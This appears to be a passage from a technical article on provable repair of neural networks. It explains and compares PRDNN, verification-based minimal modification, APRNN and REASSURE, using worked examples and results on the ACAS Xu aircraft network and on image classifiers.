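Which repair is smallest depends on how the user measures size. The ℓ₁ norm sums the sizes of all the changes. Minimizing it gives Δ₂ = 0.6, Δ₃ ≈ 1.13 and Δ₄ = 0, because at this point a change to the weight has 1.5 times the effect of the same change to the constant. The ℓ∞ norm counts only the largest change, so minimizing it splits the change evenly between Δ₃ and Δ₄, which are both 0.68. The ℓ₁ repair is more like the 2019 patches, since it tends to leave many weights unchanged.

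Because the repair must meet every requirement, a single impossible requirement leaves the user with no repair, whereas the 2019 search would have returned a partial one. The proof of impossibility covers only changes to one layer's value weights, so changing another layer may still work.

### Smooth activation functions

Decoupled networks also allow activation functions that have no straight pieces, such as tanh, an S-shaped curve. Each value unit uses the tangent line to the curve at the matching activation unit's input, rather than switching on or off. If that input is −1, tanh gives about −0.76 with a slope of 0.42, so the value unit turns its own input v into −0.76 + 0.42(v + 1). Before any repair, v is also −1, so both channels give −0.76.

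For a given input, the activation channel determines all the tangent lines, so the output is still a linear function of one layer's value weights. PRDNN can therefore repair any finite list of points. It can't repair polytopes in such a network, because the tangent lines change from one input to the next and there are no affine regions whose corners it could check.

### Repair by verification

A year earlier, Goldberger, Adi and colleagues (2020), in *Minimal Modifications of Deep Neural Networks using Verification*, had found another way to compute the smallest change to one layer. For a fixed input, the layers before the changed one always produce the same output, so the weight changes can be treated as the inputs to a new network made from the remaining layers. A verification tool searches for weight changes below some limit that give the right classification, and a binary search narrows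 down the smallest limit for which such changes exist.

This keeps the original architecture, but the later units can switch on and off as the weights change, so the search can take exponential time. The exception was the output layer, which has no units after it and, with the ℓ∞ norm, could already be repaired with a linear program. PRDNN holds the switching fixed, which makes every layer as easy to repair, in principle, as the last one.

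Goldberger and colleagues also tried to repair an ACAS Xu network. They corrected a known counterexample, ran the verifier, added the next counterexample to the list and repeated. They stopped after several days, with the verifier still checking the third modified network. Sotoudeh and Thakur compare these three points with their own repair of the same network, which covered more than 150,000 key points in under 30 seconds. The comparison is a little unfair, because the unfinished check was meant to establish the property over its whole five-dimensional region, which Sotoudeh and Thakur did not attempt with PRDNN.

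### The aircraft network again

The 2021 test used the network N₂,₉. Reluplex had found that this network violated the "weak left" property, which requires it to either repeat that advice or advise "clear of conflict". Sotoudeh and Thakur picked ten random two-dimensional slices that contained violations and repaired them all together.

Sotoudeh and Thakur had to adapt the property first, because a linear program can't express "either of these two advisories". At each key point, they required whichever of the two had scored higher in the original network. This is sound if all the corners of a linear region get the same label, but the convexity argument no longer applies if the labels differ. Suppose "clear of conflict", "weak left" and a third advisory score 10, 0 and 9 at one corner, and 0, 10 and 9 at another. Halfway between them the scores are 5, 5 and 9, so the third advisory wins. Cutting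 such regions along the line where the two permitted scores are equal would fix this, but they don't mention doing so.

The repair took 21.2 seconds, including 7 seconds to solve the linear program and 1.5 seconds to map the linear regions. Only the last layer could be repaired; the solver proved that no solution existed for any other layer.

To measure generalization, they collected 5,466 counterexamples from 12 other random slices. To measure drawdown, they sampled an equal number of points that the original network handled correctly. They also ran two forms of fine-tuning on random points from the ten slices, using as many as there were key points. Plain fine-tuning adjusts all the weights. The modified form adjusts one layer and penalizes large changes. It holds back a quarter of the points and stops when accuracy on them falls.

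| Method | Counterexamples fixed (of 5,466) | Correct points lost (of 5,466) | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provable repair, last layer | 5,176 | 0 | 21.2 seconds |
| Fine-tuning, all layers | 5,250 | 650 | stopped after 78 minutes |
| Modified fine-tuning, last two layers | all | under 1% | under 3 seconds |

Provable repair fixed 95% of the unseen counterexamples and broke nothing in the sample, which is much better evidence of generalization than the single faster slice from 2019. However, a sample of this size could easily miss a fault that affects fewer than one in 2,000 such points.

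Modified fine-tuning also did very well on the last two layers, but on the other layers it fixed fewer than 10% of the counterexamples. It also added errors on the slices it was supposed to repair. The original network got three of the sampled points wrong, while the modified versions got between 10 and 50 wrong and plain fine-tuning got 181 wrong. The best argument for provable repair here is therefore its guarantee, since a method that needs less computation could match or beat it on unseen points.

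The guarantee covers only the ten slices, not the five-dimensional property. The repaired network still violates the property on 290 of the counterexamples.

The same paper reports two tests on images. The first used SqueezeNet, a photo classifier with about 728,000 parameters that the authors cut down to nine classes. After the best repair, it classified all 752 images in a set of hard photographs correctly, and its accuracy on ordinary photographs fell by 5.3 percentage points, compared with 13 to 15 for fine-tuning. The second test repaired a digit classifier on 100 lines, each running from a clean image to a foggy version of it. This raised accuracy on a foggy test set from 19.5% to 65.5% and lowered accuracy on clean digits by 5.9 points. Fine-tuning did better on both measures with one learning rate and far worse on clean digits with another.

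### Keeping the original architecture

PRDNN inherited two drawbacks of the frozen network: the repaired network needs special software, and its output can jump at region borders. In *Sound and Complete Neural Network Repair with Minimality and Locality Guarantees*, Fu and Li (2021) cite the loss of continuity as a weakness of PRDNN.

Tao and colleagues, who include Thakur, replaced the second channel with constraints on switching in their 2023 tool, APRNN. One of their examples is a network with a single input, in which the first hidden unit is on at x = −1.5 and x = −0.5 and the other two are off. The outputs there are 0.25 and −0.25, and the specification requires both to be between −0.1 and 0.1. If w and b are the first unit's new weight and constant, the unit stays on at x = −1.5 as long as −1.5w + b ≥ 0. Similar inequalities keep the other two units off. Under these conditions the output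 at x = −1.5 is

−0.75w + 0.5b + c

where c is the constant added at the output. Everything is linear again. The solver changes w from −1 to −0.4 and c from −0.5 to −0.2, which gives outputs of exactly 0.1 and −0.1 from an ordinary ReLU network.

APRNN can also change more of the network in one step, adjusting the weights of one layer and the constants added to the signal in that layer and all later ones. Because these constants are added rather than multiplied, changing them in several layers doesn't create products of unknowns.

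Polytopes need more work because a unit may switch inside one, so APRNN first moves the switching point out of the interior. In the same example, the second hidden unit switches on at x = 2, inside the interval from 1.5 to 3 that the user wants to repair. Changing its weight from 1 to 0.75 and its constant from −2 to −2.25 moves the switch to x = 3. The network is then affine on the whole interval, and a second linear program repairs its two ends.

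This eliminates both the exact map of linear regions and the second channel. It keeps the 2019 check at the corners, which are now the corners of the user's own polytope. But the network has to become a single affine function on each polytope. The 2019 slices had more than 30,000 linear regions each, so a user who drew a large area on one of them would have to divide it up or accept a much cruder function there.

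Failing to find a repair is also weaker evidence that none exists than it is in PRDNN. The added constraints are sufficient for a correct repair but not necessary, so a repair may exist in which some unit does switch. In exchange, the method works on much larger networks. Tao and colleagues report repairing ResNet152, a very deep image classifier, and achieving better efficiency and generalization than PRDNN.

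### Small changes to weights, large changes in behaviour

Since 2019, Sotoudeh and Thakur had relied on keeping weight changes small to protect the rest of the network's behaviour. Fu and Li object that the size of a weight change "may be a poor proxy" for its effect on the function. This objection is about methods that edit weights directly, but they also criticize PRDNN because its changes can affect inputs far from the error.

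In Sotoudeh and Thakur's SqueezeNet test, each repair was the smallest possible for its layer, yet with all 752 images, accuracy fell by between 5.3 points for the best layer and 58.8 for the worst. They found that repairing later layers tended to work better, but choosing a layer with confidence requires separate test data, which the person making the repair may not have.

Goldberger and colleagues found the same problem in a digit classifier trained to give odd answers to 100 secret images as a watermark. They computed the smallest change to the output layer that would alter the answer to one of these images. When they measured the size of the change by the ℓ∞ norm, accuracy on normal digits fell from 97% to an average of 87%. With the ℓ₁ norm, the average was 94%, but accuracy dropped to 56% in the worst case.

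Fu and Li's method, REASSURE, leaves the existing weights unchanged and adds a small network for each faulty linear region. One part computes an affine correction. The other part, the support network, outputs 1 inside the region and falls to 0 a short distance outside it, which keeps the correction local and the function continuous.

In Fu and Li's example, the output is max(0, x₁ + 2x₂ − 1) + max(0, 2x₁ − x₂), and it must stay between 0 and 2 when both inputs are between 0 and 1. The only faulty region is the one where both units are on, which includes (1, 1), where the output is 3. Subtracting ½(x₁ + 2x₂ − 1) throughout the region fixes it. REASSURE finds such a correction by minimizing the largest change in the output over the region, which is a direct measure of behaviour. They prove that a patch always exists for a faulty input and that regions that don't border the repaired one keep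 their original outputs.

This locality limits generalization. A REASSURE patch corrects everything in its own region, including errors nobody has found, but it does nothing for the same fault elsewhere. PRDNN fixed 5,176 counterexamples on slices outside its specification through the kind of far-reaching change that Fu and Li want to prevent. Which method is better depends on whether the error is isolated or part of a pattern.

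Tao and colleagues took a middle course with APRNN, which minimizes changes in both the network's weights and its outputs. But it measures output changes only at the corners of the specified polytopes, so it does not directly control changes elsewhere.

### More than two dimensions

PRDNN's guarantee covers slices of at most two dimensions because the number of linear regions grows quickly with dimension. Sotoudeh and Thakur cite theoretical work suggesting that a network with m hidden units has on the order of mⁿ regions in an n-dimensional polytope. An ACAS Xu network has 300 hidden units, so going from two dimensions to five multiplies that estimate by 27 million.

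APRNN avoids this by making each polytope a single region, so it accepts polytopes of any dimension, but it still needs a list of each polytope's corners. This is easy for a box in the five inputs of ACAS Xu, which has only 32 corners, but a box that lets each of the 784 pixels of a digit image vary has 2⁷⁸⁴, far too many to list.

REASSURE can repair a region without using its corners. Fu and Li describe the region by the inequalities that bound it, then use linear-programming duality to replace the search for the worst point in the region with an equivalent problem about those inequalities. The size of that problem depends on the number of inequalities, not the number of corners. But this works within one linear region at a time, so a large area that crosses many regions still needs many patches.

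### From repair to editing

Thakur continued this work with Zhe Tao and Stephanie Nawas in *Provable Repair of Vision Transformers* (2024). Vision transformers are image classifiers that weigh the parts of an image against one another using smooth functions, so their input space doesn't divide into affine pieces and the 2019 map can't describe them.

Tao and Thakur's *Provable Editing of Deep Neural Networks using Parametric Linear Relaxation* appeared at NeurIPS the same year. A linear relaxation bounds a nonlinear function above and below with linear functions. These bounds are looser than an exact map, but a program can compute them for inputs with many dimensions.

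The Davis Automated Reasoning Group now uses the term "provable repair and editing", and its examples include constraints on a network's gradients, which measure how quickly the outputs change as the inputs change. With these constraints, a user could limit how sharply a network reacts to a small change in its input. There was no direct way to express such a limit with the pairs of polytopes used in 2019.
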